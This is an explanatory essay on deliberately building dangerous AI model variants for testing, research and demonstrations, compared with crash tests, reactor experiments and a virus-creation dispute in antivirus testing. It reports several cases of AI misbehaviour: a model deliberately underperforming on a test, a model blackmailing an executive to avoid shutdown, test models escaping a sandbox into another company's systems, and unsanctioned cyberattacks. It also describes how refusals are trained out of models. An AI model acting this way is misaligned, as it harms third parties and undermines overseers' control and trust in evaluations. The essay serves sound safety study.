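# Building dangerous AI models on purpose: for safety tests, for research and as public warnings

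## What counts as building a dangerous model on purpose

Before OpenAI released its language model gpt-oss in 2025, the company's researchers trained a copy to be as capable as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity. Anyone can download and alter gpt-oss's trained parameters, and the researchers wanted to estimate the worst an attacker could do with the model once it was public. They did not release the altered copy (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*).

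That copy was a dangerous variant, meaning a version of a model that someone has deliberately made more able or more likely to do harm than the version meant for release. AI companies, government testing bodies and campaigning non-profits build such variants or work with them. The practice resembles red teaming, in which people attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses, but a red team can do its whole job without changing the system. Building a dangerous variant means changing the system first, and the project may produce a new model file. Projects differ so much in whether they produce such a file, and in what it can do, that the phrase "building a dangerous model" means little unless one specifies the act.

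### Training, safeguards and sandboxes

A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters or weights, which training adjusts until the model's output comes close to what the developer wants. Most of the computing goes into the first stage, when the model learns patterns from an enormous amount of text. Fine-tuning is later training on a smaller, chosen set of tasks or examples. According to the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), it is ordinarily used to fit a model to a specific task or make it more useful in general. The same procedure can also teach a model to break into computers or to stop refusing requests. It costs much less than training from scratch, so people who could never have built a model can still change one. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model such as gpt-oss and fine-tune it in this way.

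Developers also use fine-tuning to teach a model to refuse harmful requests. The other safeguards are outside the model, and consist of filters that block dangerous requests and answers, and monitoring of what users do. A company that runs a model on its own computers can use all of these safeguards, but someone who downloads an open-weight model gets only the refusals and can train them away.

Developers keep helpful-only models for their own tests. These versions follow instructions, including harmful ones, without the usual refusals. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the language model Claude Opus 4.6 describes its helpful-only snapshots as versions without safeguards and other harmlessness training. Anthropic tested several of them, from different points in training, alongside the version it meant to release. It was still using a helpful-only version in September 2026, to test how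 well a model could run an influence campaign.

Tests of this kind often let a model run programs in a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep a program's actions from reaching real systems. Inside it, a model can attack dummy machines on a dummy network. A sandbox can fail to contain a model. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation had found a way out of their isolated environment and broken into systems at Hugging Face, another AI company. Carter Musheno recounts the incident in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington.

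### What a model can do and what it tends to do

Capability is what a model can do, and how well. Disposition, often called "propensity" in the literature, is what it tends to do when it has a choice. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) bases its whole testing scheme on this division, with one family of tests for dangerous capabilities and another for whether a model is inclined to use them harmfully. The paper had contributors from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, among other places, and the division remains in use.

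A variant can be dangerous because of its capability or its disposition. A model that excels at breaking into computers and does exactly what its user tells it has no fault of disposition, but a criminal could use it to do harm. A model that deceives its operators has a serious fault, but it can do little harm if it is too weak to plan more than a few steps ahead. CSIS likewise says that a model can be dangerous without being misaligned, meaning that it pursues ends its developers and users did not intend, and misaligned without being dangerous. When a model has both high capability and a bad disposition, the danger no longer depends on a malicious human. In September 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on the software supply chain in simulations, and did so more often than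 earlier OpenAI models. Mounting such attacks took capability, and doing so without authorisation reflected the model's disposition.

A tester sees only a model's behaviour, so it is hard to separate what the model can do from what it is willing to do. The release version of gpt-oss scored zero on one set of long-form biology questions, which Wallace and colleagues attribute to refusal. Taken alone, the score would have badly understated what the model knew about biology. A model may also underperform without saying so. The first part of the CSIS guide describes an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which a model taking a chemistry test found a note saying that it would not be deployed if it did too well, and reasoned that it should get only some of the answers right. Testers therefore use better prompts, extra tools or further training to get a model to show the most it can do,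 which is called capability elicitation. Much of the work of building dangerous variants starts from this need.

Shevlane and colleagues offer a rule of thumb based mainly on capability. Developers should treat a model as highly dangerous if its skills would be enough for extreme harm, assuming it is misused or misaligned. This caution is sensible where an outsider can remove a good disposition by fine-tuning, but the rule leaves open which skills count. CSIS considers a skill dangerous when it materially weakens some constraint on a credible path to harm, and that depends on who holds the model. For example, a state that already has centrifuges can make better use of an explanation of uranium enrichment than a lone amateur can, so the same model can be a much graver hazard in the state's hands.

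### Five acts

The mildest approach is to test a model without changing it. In an Anthropic experiment described in the CSIS guide, a model working inside a simulated company read fictional emails showing that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair, and it tried to blackmail him. The researchers invented the situation but did not alter the model. Such a test creates no new model, but Shevlane and colleagues warn that the information it produces can be hazardous. They say that results may encourage others to invest in a weapon by showing that it is possible, that other people can fine-tune their own models on the test questions, and that a method for drawing out a hidden skill may work on similar models.

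Testing with the safeguards removed goes a step further and takes two forms, which differ in what they leave behind. In the first, someone switches off the outer filters. AISI does this as a trusted partner of the developers, and did so in the cyber tests covered by its August 2026 incident report. OpenAI, whose GPT-5.6 Sol was among the models tested, says the purpose is to measure underlying capability. Nothing new remains once the filters are back on. The danger arises during the test session, and in this case AISI's monitoring detected data leaving one of the test systems through an anonymity network.

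In the second form, someone trains the refusals out of the model, or keeps a copy that never had them. The resulting model will help anyone with anything it can do, but it has no skill that the original lacked. When Wallace and colleagues rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests, its refusals fell almost to nothing while its results on a general science test held steady. Palisade Research, an American non-profit, says in *About Palisade* that one of its projects removed the safety training from Llama 3, Meta's open-weight model, in minutes. If an outsider can do this so quickly to a public model, one more stripped copy adds little danger. A stripped copy of a stronger model that nobody outside the company can access could add more.

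Commercial practice has made this category harder to define. In June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5, for general use, has added safeguards that block work in high-risk fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted and is available on a more restricted basis. Mythos 5 lacks those particular safeguards, as many test models do, but it was meant for release. Whether it counts as a dangerous variant depends on which release is taken as the baseline, and it seems more useful to ask who has access to it.

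Training a model in a harmful skill creates weights that can do what no earlier version could. It also produces data and a training recipe, which can spread separately from the weights. In practice, this training rarely happens on its own. OpenAI's project combined it with removing safeguards, and the gains its researchers saw in biology came partly from lost refusals and partly from added skill. Shevlane and colleagues distinguish fine-tuning an existing model with off-the-shelf methods from work in which producing the dangerous skill would itself count as a research contribution. They find the second kind arguably comparable to gain-of-function research, the virology experiments that give an organism new or stronger abilities, and suggest that it may need very high security and a demanding risk assessment.

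Intention matters here because ordinary development also improves harmful skills. Companies train their models heavily on writing code, and a model that writes code well has some of the skills needed to attack it. Such a model is not a dangerous variant if its makers intend to release it as it is, though it may be more dangerous than many variants.

Training in misalignment changes what a model tends to do, and may leave its skills unchanged. Researchers call the result a model organism, after the mice and fruit flies used in biology labs, because they deliberately give the model a known form of misalignment in order to study it. They might, for example, train a model to write sound code except when a certain word appears in the request. The resulting model may do harm when nobody has asked it to. An unused helpful-only model is dangerous mainly if somebody steals or misuses it. If a model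 is both misaligned and capable, the developer also has to guard against the model itself, which Shevlane and colleagues list alongside insiders and outsiders among the threats that security has to cover. If the misaligned model is small and weak, the extra danger may be close to nil.

The last act is to stage a demonstration for an audience. Shevlane and colleagues recommended "educational demonstrations" for policymakers, the public and company leaders, in the form of videos or interactive displays, with the test results alongside as evidence of rigour. A demonstration can use an unmodified model, a stripped one, one with a trained-in fault, or a recording of an earlier experiment, so it need not involve creating a model. It creates a public video or display and a belief in the people who see it, and that belief may be false even if everything shown is genuine. CSIS remarks that findings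 of deception and blackmail are easy to misread because they come from stress tests in which researchers deliberately set up the conflict, and ordinary use looks nothing like that.

These acts are ordered by how much the researchers create, with the demonstration last because its product leaves the laboratory. The order does not reflect danger, since a helpful-only copy of the world's strongest model, two steps up the scale, could do far more damage than a toy model with a carefully planted fault.

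### Three purposes

People build dangerous variants of models to measure a risk, to study a fault, or to persuade somebody. The same model can serve more than one of these purposes, and people tend to call them all "research" in public discussion. But the model has to meet different requirements for each purpose, and a good reason for one is not automatically a reason for the others.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes an Anthropic trial meant to measure how much Claude helps people plan to acquire biological weapons. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a comprehensive plan. One group had only basic internet resources, and another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte marked the plans against a detailed rubric, and the gap between the groups' marks gives an estimate of how much the model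 helped. With the safeguards on, the trial would largely have measured the safeguards. Groups of that size can reliably show only a large difference, so a small gap would give limited reassurance. Building a variant for measurement is justified when the result could change a decision. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company used altered copies and comparisons to find out whether an attacker could fine-tune the model up to the company's "High" level of capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity, and whether releasing it would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. The variant also needs to resemble the real threat, because testing a copy much weaker than an attacker could make would understate the danger.

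Researchers may plant a fault in a model to learn how it arises, how to detect it and whether a treatment removes it. Such knowledge is needed, since researchers who find deceptive behaviour in staged tests cannot fully explain it or confidently prevent it, according to CSIS. But this purpose justifies planting only the fault under study. Researchers studying how a hidden behaviour survives retraining have no reason to make the model better at virology as well, or to use a large model if a small one shows the fault clearly. The weakness of this research is that a planted fault may not behave like one that arose by accident, so researchers have to argue separately that it does.

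Some organisations demonstrate AI risks in order to persuade people. "We build demonstrations of AI risks for policymakers and the public," Palisade's research lead, Dmitrii Volkov, says in *High Integrity Research Practices at Palisade*, a talk about how the group keeps its findings solid under public attention. Palisade openly aims to raise policymakers' awareness and to slow potentially dangerous research. There is nothing improper in this, and a legislator who has watched a model misbehave may quickly understand what a table of scores would not get across. But a demonstration needs a different justification from a measurement. It has to show a real danger, let the audience tell how much of it the researchers arranged, and work better than a safer demonstration would have.

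One piece of work can legitimately serve two of these purposes. Palisade Research reports that its experiments on models that resist shutdown have given policymakers a concrete example of the problem of control. But the purposes call for different designs. To measure how often something happens, researchers must count the unremarkable runs as well as the striking ones. To study a fault, they may exaggerate it, which makes the model useless as evidence of how common the fault is. The audience for a public warning remembers the striking run and the exaggerated fault. OpenAI's release decision justified training an altered copy of gpt-oss, but it would not have justified showing that copy to a committee of legislators.

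## Crash tests and other destructive tests

Car safety laboratories wreck new cars on purpose, and engineers have destroyed a nuclear reactor and an airliner to learn how they fail. Building a dangerous variant of an AI model can look like the same kind of work. If it is, it should be acceptable for the same reasons, which are easiest to see in particular tests, including one that ended in disaster.

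### How a car crash test works

Euro NCAP's *Crash Protection Frontal Impact Protocol* (2026) sets out the current European rules for head-on crash tests. Euro NCAP rates the safety of new cars, and a car can earn up to 40 points for frontal protection. Twenty come from an offset crash, in which the car and a moving barrier collide with only part of their fronts overlapping. Ten come from a full-width crash into a concrete block that weighs at least 70 tonnes and has a crushable face, and ten from sled tests and computer simulations.

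WardsAuto, a trade publication, describes an offset crash under this year's rules at an indoor facility in the Netherlands. The laboratory sent a new Zeekr X, an electric car, down a track towards a 1,500-kilogram barrier on wheels, which stands in for another vehicle. The two met at a combined speed of 100 kilometres an hour. The barrier weighed 1,400 kilograms until this year, and was made heavier because European cars are getting heavier.

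Before a Euro NCAP crash test, staff control almost everything that could affect the result. In the offset test they put a dummy the size of an average man in the driver's seat, one the size of a small woman beside it and two child dummies in the back. They place the driver dummy's hip within 13 millimetres of a calculated point, set its knees 270 millimetres apart, give or take 10, and lightly tape its thumbs to the steering wheel. The angle between car and barrier may be off by no more than two degrees. The manufacturer's representatives may watch and ask for corrections, but they may not change anything that could influence the test. Staff warn a representative who does so, and ask them to leave if it happens again. A manufacturer may also predict the injury readings, but it must submit its predictions before preparation begins, and a prediction counts only if the measured value comes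 close to it.

During the crash, sensors take at least 20,000 readings a second. They record the loads on the dummies, the pull on the seat belts, the deceleration of the car body and the voltage of the battery. Most injury readings are scored against two limits. In the offset test, for example, chest compression of the driver dummy scores full marks below 35 millimetres and none at 60 or above.

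After the crash, staff check whether any door came open, measure how far the structure pushed into the cabin and scan the dented barrier. They try to lift the dummies out without moving the front seats, but may cut the seats out as a last resort. Inspectors then take off points for faults such as an airbag that opened incorrectly. The crash severely damaged the Zeekr, though rescuers could open all its doors. The test left a set of readings and the dummies, one of which has a list price above 1.3 million euros.

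### The reactor that Argonne blew up

In the early 1950s Samuel Untermyer, a scientist at Argonne National Laboratory, thought that steam bubbles would make a water-cooled reactor safer, although the conventional view was that they would make it behave erratically and perhaps overheat. The water in such a reactor slows the neutrons that keep the chain reaction going, so when some of it boils away the reaction should weaken by itself. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Imagining the Worst* (2024), he and his colleagues set up a small reactor called BORAX-I in the Idaho desert and ran more than two hundred experiments on it in fourteen months. They raised the power gradually, and each time the reactor shut itself down before its fuel plates melted.

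By 1954 Argonne had designed a successor, and the team proposed to push the old reactor until it broke. *Experimental Investigation of the Self-Limitation of Power During Reactivity Transients* (Dietrich, 1955) explains that the team wanted a power surge that would just begin to melt the fuel, because they judged that point the most informative. They discussed the plan beforehand with the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) and its advisory committee on reactor safety. They predicted that the surge would release about 80 megajoules and melt about 4 per cent of the fuel plates. Walter Zinn, who led the laboratory, told the commission that in the worst case imaginable the site would be out of use for some weeks while workers decontaminated it.

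The operators sat in a trailer half a mile from the reactor and let nobody go closer. On the first day the meteorologist called off the test because of the wind. The team wanted a light north-easterly to carry any fallout over uninhabited desert. When that wind came, five two-man teams in radio-equipped vehicles were ready to measure radiation, highway police were ready to close the nearest main road, and drivers were warming up evacuation buses.

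On 22 July the crew ejected a control rod from the core by remote control, and the reactor exploded. It released about 135 megajoules, roughly 70 per cent more than predicted, and most of the fuel plates melted. The blast burst the steel tank, threw a 2,200-pound control mechanism about 30 feet into the air and scattered pieces of fuel up to 300 feet away. Half a mile away, the radiation level jumped, then fell by more than 90 per cent within about thirty seconds. Two hours later the wind reversed, and that afternoon an air monitor elsewhere on the test station measured five times the normal background radiation. The reading was normal again the next day.

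Dietrich attributes the bad prediction to extrapolation from very few earlier runs. Idaho National Laboratory adds that the crew were afraid a stuck rod would spoil the show for their official guests, and decided to "give it everything" when they ejected it. That probably made little difference, because the power rose slightly more slowly than planned. It took about 2.6 milliseconds to multiply by 2.7, and the team had expected 2.0 to 2.5 milliseconds. There was also talk of using dynamite if the reactor fizzled, which would have made the test a staged spectacle, like some rigged vehicle crashes on television. The AEC table *Criticality Accidents in USAEC Facilities, 1945-1970* lists the test as an accident caused by the low estimate, but notes that the destruction was intentional.

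Contamination made further experiments there impractical. Argonne salvaged the control equipment, buried the rest where it lay and set up the next reactor about 200 yards away. The outcome seems to have been slightly worse than Zinn's worst case.

The team had learned that a reactor that shuts itself down safely in two hundred smaller surges can still explode in a larger one. Dietrich thought the explosion was more informative than the predicted result would have been, since nobody had data on such pressures. The AEC also wanted to put small reactors on university campuses, and needed to know how large a surge their design could safely allow with students operating them. To find out, engineers built a new series of test reactors, deliberately destroyed the core of one in 1962, and sent their results to the bodies that set licensing requirements.

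### An airliner with no crew

Thirty years after BORAX-I, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and NASA crashed a four-engine Boeing 720 on a dry lake in California. Fuel that sprays from torn tanks can form a mist and burn as a fireball. The FAA had an additive meant to keep kerosene from misting and wanted to try it in a realistic crash. According to the FAA's *Summary Report--Full-Scale Transport Controlled Impact Demonstration Program* (1987), planners reviewed 933 airliner accidents, kept the 175 they classed as survivable and designed a crash of that kind. The aircraft would land on its belly, and steel blades fixed in the ground would cut open its wing tanks.

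A pilot on the ground flew the aircraft by remote control. It first made fourteen flights with a crew on board as a precaution, during which it practised 69 approaches. On 1 December 1984 it took off with only dummies in the seats. Security police had sealed off the area and helicopters had searched it. Spectators stood well outside the zone where the aircraft might come down, and a separate system could end the flight if the pilot lost control.

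The aircraft's speed and rate of descent were close to plan, but it was still rolling from side to side as the pilot tried to line it up. NASA's *Controlled Impact Demonstration* (2009) recounts that the left wing dropped and struck first, which swung the nose round. The FAA measured the heading as 13 degrees off, when only one degree was allowed. The first engine hit the ground 410 feet short of the target, when only 125 feet was allowed. One of the steel blades then tore into a running engine, and fuel poured over it as the wing broke. The flames around the fuselage died down after nine seconds, but firefighters needed more than an hour to put the fire out completely.

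The two agencies disagreed about the additive. The FAA reported that it gave limited but significant protection, while NASA's fact sheet calls it ineffective. *Full-Scale Transport controlled Impact Demonstration*, a paper in NASA's archive, describes the crash as much more severe than planned and a setback for the fuel researchers. The FAA stopped trying to make airlines use the additive. A rule for all airlines ought to depend on how often the additive would help, and one crash that missed its planned conditions cannot show that, although it can show that the additive fails in some accidents. The agencies also differ on the value of the other experiments on board. The FAA got little from its cabin fire tests because the fire damaged so much, whereas NASA says that data from the cabin helped with later rules on fire-retardant materials.

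The crash partly failed as an experiment. It did not endanger the public, because the planners had cleared enough ground to allow for the aircraft missing its target.

### The safety test at Chernobyl

In April 1986, staff at the Soviet power station at Chernobyl set out to test a safety feature, without meaning to break anything. If the station lost power, its emergency generators would need some time to start. According to the Hong Kong Observatory's *The Chernobyl accident*, the staff wanted to know whether a turbine that was still spinning down could run the cooling system in the meantime. They had tried this the year before, Nuclear Engineering International reports, but the voltage fell too quickly, and they now had new regulators to test.

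The organisers of the Chernobyl test regarded it as essentially an electrical test. According to the World Nuclear Association's *Sequence of Events*, they did not coordinate properly with the people responsible for the reactor's safety, so the programme lacked adequate precautions. The plan went to the government regulator in January 1986, and IChemE, the chemical engineers' professional body, says the plant's managers took the lack of a reply as approval. The official Soviet report, quoted by the Los Angeles Times (1986), acknowledged that Soviet rules did not forbid such a test on an operating reactor. The BORAX-I test, by contrast, went before an advisory committee that knew its purpose.

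The managers kept the reactor running so that they could repeat the test if necessary, and they disabled most of its emergency shutdown systems partly for the same reason. Argonne had done something similar in November 1955, when Zinn disconnected the automatic shutdown of another Idaho reactor because it would have stopped the reactor before the fuel reached the temperature he wanted. He warned the AEC that the core might melt if the manual shutdown was badly timed, and at the critical moment an assistant misunderstood the operator and used a slow control rod instead of a fast one. Relying on people to react in time was risky in Idaho too, but that reactor was at a remote test station and the authorities knew it might melt.

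At Chernobyl the operators also carried on after conditions had departed from the plan. They were supposed to run the test at about 30 per cent of full power, but according to a summary by IChemE they ran it at a lower and less stable level, and later than planned, soon after a change of shift. IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), a report by advisers to the UN's nuclear agency, explains that in this state steam in the core strengthened the chain reaction, although the design documents said that it would weaken it. At BORAX-I, steam had weakened the reaction. Chernobyl's emergency rods took 18 seconds to go in fully, compared with about one second at BORAX-I, and their first movement could increase the reaction in the lower part of the core. The operators had little or no experience of controlling the reactor in this condition, and the reactor had no containment building to hold in whatever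 escaped.

Soviet experts at first mostly blamed operators who had broken the rules. The 1992 report revised that account, and the IAEA's director general wrote in its foreword that poor communication and unclear responsibility had been critical factors. An article in Nuclear Engineering International defends the test's preparation, conceding that the safety section of the programme looked blank but maintaining that the staff took all the necessary measures. Even if they did, they were preparing for a reactor that behaved as its documents described, and this one did not.

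### Five conditions for a destructive test

The tests that caused no public harm had five things in common, though some fit more neatly than others.

First, the hazard was already in the product, or soon would be. If a car model has a weak door frame, every car of that model has it before the laboratory crashes one. Argonne built BORAX-I for experiments, but a commercial reactor might have the same kind of surge that Argonne staged, and the AEC was preparing to license commercial reactors.

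Second, physical limits capped the energy. A 1,500-kilogram barrier moving at 50 kilometres an hour carries about 145 kilojoules. BORAX-I released more than 900 times as much. Its engineers badly underestimated the release, but the small core held a limited amount of fuel, and half a mile of desert left room for the error. A test can therefore be acceptable without an exact prediction if the safety margin is larger than any plausible mistake.

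The third condition is that nobody can copy what the test leaves behind. A thief who took a crashed Zeekr would have only scrap. The fragments of BORAX-I were dangerous, but Argonne could check whether any were missing. In the weeks after the explosion, its staff measured the radiation from all the pieces and compared it with what the whole core should have given off. This rough comparison gave no sign that any large part had left the area. An AI developer cannot check for theft this way, because copying a model's file leaves the original in place.

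Fourth, the object did not adapt to the test. Some cars now have restraints that adjust to the occupant and may not work with a dummy, but Euro NCAP simply lets the laboratory set the occupant type by hand. A language model, however, may recognise a test and deliberately do badly, as in the chemistry experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research.

The last condition is that bystanders stay out of reach, and that requires planning for the object to end up in the wrong place.

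The Chernobyl test met three of these five conditions. The dangerous design was already in service, nobody could copy the wreck, and the reactor could not respond to being tested. The test still ended in disaster because it failed the other two conditions. Nobody had limited how much energy the reactor could release or planned for the surrounding population.

### The falling aircraft and the hidden weakness

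Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher and co-founder of the non-profit Guidelight AI Standards, illustrates the last condition with a comparison. He spoke to the news site Transformer for *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, after OpenAI's test models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. He likens such an incident to a new aircraft that crashes on a test flight and lands on "people who weren't even passengers". The article contrasts this with a car company that lets its staff race souped-up trucks in an enclosed arena, with engines that work only inside it. The drivers may hurt themselves, but nobody outside is at risk.

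Adler is right about who bears the risk. A test pilot accepts the danger of the flight, but Hugging Face had not accepted any risk. However, the FAA and NASA had planned for the possibility that the aircraft would stray, so the comparison is a stronger argument against testing in a badly chosen place than against testing itself. Finding a suitable place is difficult for AI, because half a mile of desert gives no protection against a program with a network connection. Testers use a sandbox instead, but a model, unlike an aircraft that has lost control, may look for a way out and find one.

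Defenders of dangerous variants can use the first condition to argue that the harmful skill was already latent in the model, like a weakness in a car, and that testers only reveal it. This argument gets weaker the more the testers have to add. If a few minutes of fine-tuning remove the refusals and the model then gives expert help with an attack, it already had the skill. But researchers who have to assemble specialist data and devise a new training method have created much of the danger themselves, like a crash-test laboratory that has to saw through a door frame before it gives way. OpenAI's altered copy of gpt-oss lies between these two cases.

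Another problem with the reply is that a latent skill in a model does little damage until somebody draws it out, whereas a weak door frame injures people in ordinary accidents even if nobody has discovered it. The reply therefore works best for open-weight models, where outsiders could draw the skill out anyway.

### The five acts against the five conditions

The table applies the conditions to the five acts of building or showing a dangerous model. Removing safeguards has two rows, one for each form.

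| Act | Hazard already in the product | Harm bounded | Nothing dangerous to copy | Object does not adapt | Bystanders out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing an unchanged model | Yes | By its skills and its access | No new model, though test methods can spread | No | If the sandbox holds |
| Switching off outer filters | Yes | By its skills and its access | No new model | No | If the sandbox holds |
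| Training out refusals | The skill is, the willingness is not | By the skills it already had | No | No | If the sandbox holds and nobody steals the copy |
| Training in a harmful skill | Only in part | Uncertain before training | No | No | If the sandbox holds and nobody steals the copy |
| Training in misalignment | Usually not | Yes, if the model is weak | No, but a weak copy is of little use | No | Easier with a weak model |
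| Staging a demonstration | Depends on the model shown | Yes, with a recording | Yes, if the recording gives no method away | Yes, with a recording | Yes, with a recording |

The first two rows are closest to a crash test, because the testers study the product more or less as it is. But a capable model meets the last condition only as long as its sandbox contains it, so calling such work a crash test doesn't show whether it is safe to run.

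Training a model to be misaligned fails the first condition almost by definition, because the researchers plant the fault themselves. The comparison with a crash test therefore can't justify the work, although using a weak model makes the other conditions easier to meet. Demonstrations can often avoid the risk altogether by showing a recording of an earlier run, which can't adapt or escape.

The crash-test comparison fits worst when a model is trained in a harmful skill. The skill is at least partly new, the model file is worth stealing, and nobody knows exactly how capable the model will be until training ends. Researchers can borrow Argonne's method of increasing the power in small steps and checking the result each time. But Argonne's engineers could not tell from two hundred harmless surges how violent the last one would be, so a developer who relies on this method needs containment that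 would hold even if the final model were much stronger than the earlier steps suggested.

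## The antivirus industry's rule against writing new viruses

A computer virus is just as dangerous after a test, and anyone who gets the file can copy it. People who make and test antivirus software have argued for decades about whether a tester may write a new virus. In 2006 most of them said no. That year John Hawes of Virus Bulletin, a British trade magazine that also tests antivirus products, wrote in *Respecting the testing* (Hawes, 2006) that one of the industry's most strongly held convictions was that creating viruses is never justified, and that the industry would not employ anyone who did so. He was writing about a consumer organisation that had just broken the rule.

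### The Consumer Reports test

In August 2006 ConsumerReports.org, the website of a US non-profit that tests consumer products, announced that it had created 5,500 new virus variants and used them to test 12 antivirus products in a laboratory. *Virus-creating magazine slammed* (Dunn, 2006) quotes the website's explanation that the variants came from six categories of known viruses, the kind people were most likely to encounter in real life. A consultancy, Independent Security Evaluators, supplied the variants, but Hawes reports that its president, Avi Rubin, dissociated himself from the tests.

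The organisation had a good reason to want viruses that nobody had seen. Antivirus products relied heavily on signatures, which are patterns that identify known viruses. A vendor can write a signature only after examining a specimen, so a new virus can spread for hours or days before customers have any protection. To cover that gap, vendors had added heuristics, which are rules for spotting suspicious features in a program that matches no signature. Testing a product only on known viruses shows how complete its list of signatures is, but very little about its heuristics.

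Evon Beckford, who directed electronics operations at the organisation, told the technology news site Datamation that nobody would need prediction if signatures arrived instantly. He said the firm had altered known viruses instead of inventing exotic ones because most new viruses are modifications of old ones, and inexperienced virus writers in particular start from something that already works.

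### What the critics objected to

The most common complaint was that the world already had enough viruses. In Virus Bulletin's *Test company creates malware* (2006), Hawes asked why anyone in a responsible position would want to add more. Graham Cluley of the antivirus company Sophos said there were already more than 185,000, and compared the test to a magazine lighting fires around the country to see which fire station responds fastest. David Emm of Kaspersky Lab, another antivirus company, said it was adding about 200 signatures a day.

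This argument works only if testers can learn what they need from existing viruses, and the critics had a method for that. David Harley, an independent researcher, described it in an open letter to the research director of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, who had called the Consumer Reports test fair and rigorous. In a retrospective test, the tester stops updating a product on a chosen date, waits, and then runs it against viruses that appeared after that date. Criminals wrote all of these viruses, and the product has no signatures for them, so it must rely on its heuristics. In *AV Testing SANS virus creation*, Harley (2006) considered this test better and less contentious.

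Other critics feared a leak. Igor Muttik of McAfee warned that viruses made for testing or teaching can escape and cause real trouble, and Hawes reports that some people were already wondering who would be legally liable. Even if the new viruses stayed under control, they would create work for the industry. Consumer Reports had suggested handing them over to experts, and analysts would then have to examine thousands of viruses that had never infected a customer.

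Harley's main complaint was that Consumer Reports had published only the barest outline of its method, so outsiders could not tell whether the 5,500 files were working viruses. He had seen earlier testers use collections full of text files, corrupted programs and "viruses" that could not reproduce, and he knew that automatic virus generators often produce duds. If most of the files were duds, the products that flagged the most files would have scored best by raising the most false alarms.

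Even working variants might have been a poor test of real protection. Harley notes that criminals put serious effort into adjusting a virus until the leading products no longer detect it. Variants made without that effort could be much easier to catch than the next real virus. Practitioners disagreed about how much this mattered. On one security mailing list, a participant thought that writing a new virus was probably the best way to test detection of new viruses. Drsolly (2006), in *Consumer Reports Slammed for Creating 'Test' Viruses*, replied that it was about as good as throwing dice.

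Only the fear of a leak is mainly an objection about danger. The complaints about documentation and realism are about method, and Consumer Reports could have answered the documentation complaint by letting an independent laboratory check the files. The argument that existing viruses are enough for testing is about need. If a safer test gives the same answer, even a small risk is not worth taking, though this does not show that a new virus is dangerous.

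These arguments don't show that creating a virus is never justified. Harley himself would not say "never", and in cases other than testing heuristics he left the decision to the individual researcher. The industry may also have wanted an absolute rule to protect its reputation. Harley observes that much of the public believed antivirus companies wrote the viruses themselves, and a company that followed such a rule could simply reply that it never wrote any.

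Consumer Reports was soon criticised for the opposite mistake, testing anti-spyware products only with Spycar, a set of harmless programs that imitate the behaviour of spyware. Virus Bulletin's *Testing patience* (2006) treated this as a further blow to the organisation's credibility, because the test had involved no actual spyware. This was consistent with the earlier criticism, since in both cases the critics wanted testers to use real specimens. But a low score on a safe substitute like Spycar might not mean much, because a product that ignores a harmless program has arguably done its job.

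### The case for the defence

Larry Seltzer, a security columnist who had tested antivirus products himself, thought the industry was overreacting. In *Ethics and Virus Testing*, Seltzer (2006) defended the decision to create viruses for the test, but not the test's quality, and admitted that he had read only the published method and not the results. He said a careless tester might release a virus, but careless people cause all kinds of harm with computers, and test viruses had no notorious history of escaping. He also saw a double standard, because the industry respected researchers who look for software flaws and write programs to exploit them, although in his view their work had harmed innocent people far more than virus research had.

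The double standard may have been real, but it could equally be a reason for researchers who study software flaws to take more care. Seltzer is more persuasive about the critics' substitute, the retrospective test, which he had once tried for a magazine. The test was usable but imperfect, because a tester had to freeze a product long enough to collect a good sample of new viruses, and by then its vendor had replaced it.

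A writer for the German technology site heise compared the critics to Mercedes dealers who complain about the "elk test", in which a driver swerves sharply as if to avoid an animal, by saying that there are enough real accidents to study. Kaspersky replied in Securelist's *Good guys doing bad things, part 2* that it had nothing against controlled laboratory tests, provided that the viruses already existed in the same form outside the laboratory. It argued that if testers began competing to trick products with new viruses, they would save criminals some of the work, and that a promise to keep those viruses private was irrelevant.

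The heise writer was right about method. Buyers want to know how an antivirus product will handle new viruses, and a test restricted to viruses already in circulation can show that only by withholding the product's updates and testing it against viruses that appeared later. Kaspersky had the better case on danger, because a stolen test virus is as useful to a criminal as to a tester. But the company was too quick to dismiss the testers' promise to keep their viruses private. A test virus saves criminals effort only if it, or the idea behind it, gets out of the laboratory, so the danger depends mostly on how reliable that promise is.

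The vendors also had money at stake. Peter Firstbrook of Gartner, a market research firm, called them ridiculous and said that they all did well on known viruses because they merely reacted to new ones. Harley conceded that the signature model was better for vendors' revenue than for customers' protection. Testers were not wholly independent either. Hawes wrote that testing organisations relied on the industry they served and abided by its beliefs. Sunbelt Blog, written at a security company, acknowledged that some people saw the protest as whining by greedy firms. Harley's questions about the files were fair whatever the vendors' motives, but the commercial motive is a reason for caution when vendors say that the test most likely to embarrass them is unnecessary.

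### How the rule loosened

In February 2008 several vendors and testing bodies founded the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO) to agree on common standards. In October 2009 it adopted a paper on the creation of malware, the general term for viruses and other malicious software, which did not repeat the absolute rule. The current edition, *Issues Involved in the “Creation” of Samples for Testing* (2016), sets out a debate and leaves readers to decide. It is firm on only a few points. Samples must not leave the laboratory, AMTSO does not condone releasing them to the public under any circumstances, and testers should never disclose samples that use previously unknown techniques, because malware authors could learn from them.

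Much of the debate is about what counts as creating malware. One side holds that any change to an existing virus makes a new variant. The other defines a virus by what it can do, so a repackaged virus is new only if it gains an ability. Both sides agree that writing a new sample counts as creation, even if it uses only familiar techniques. Because Consumer Reports did not explain how its variants were made, nobody could say whether making them counted as creating malware.

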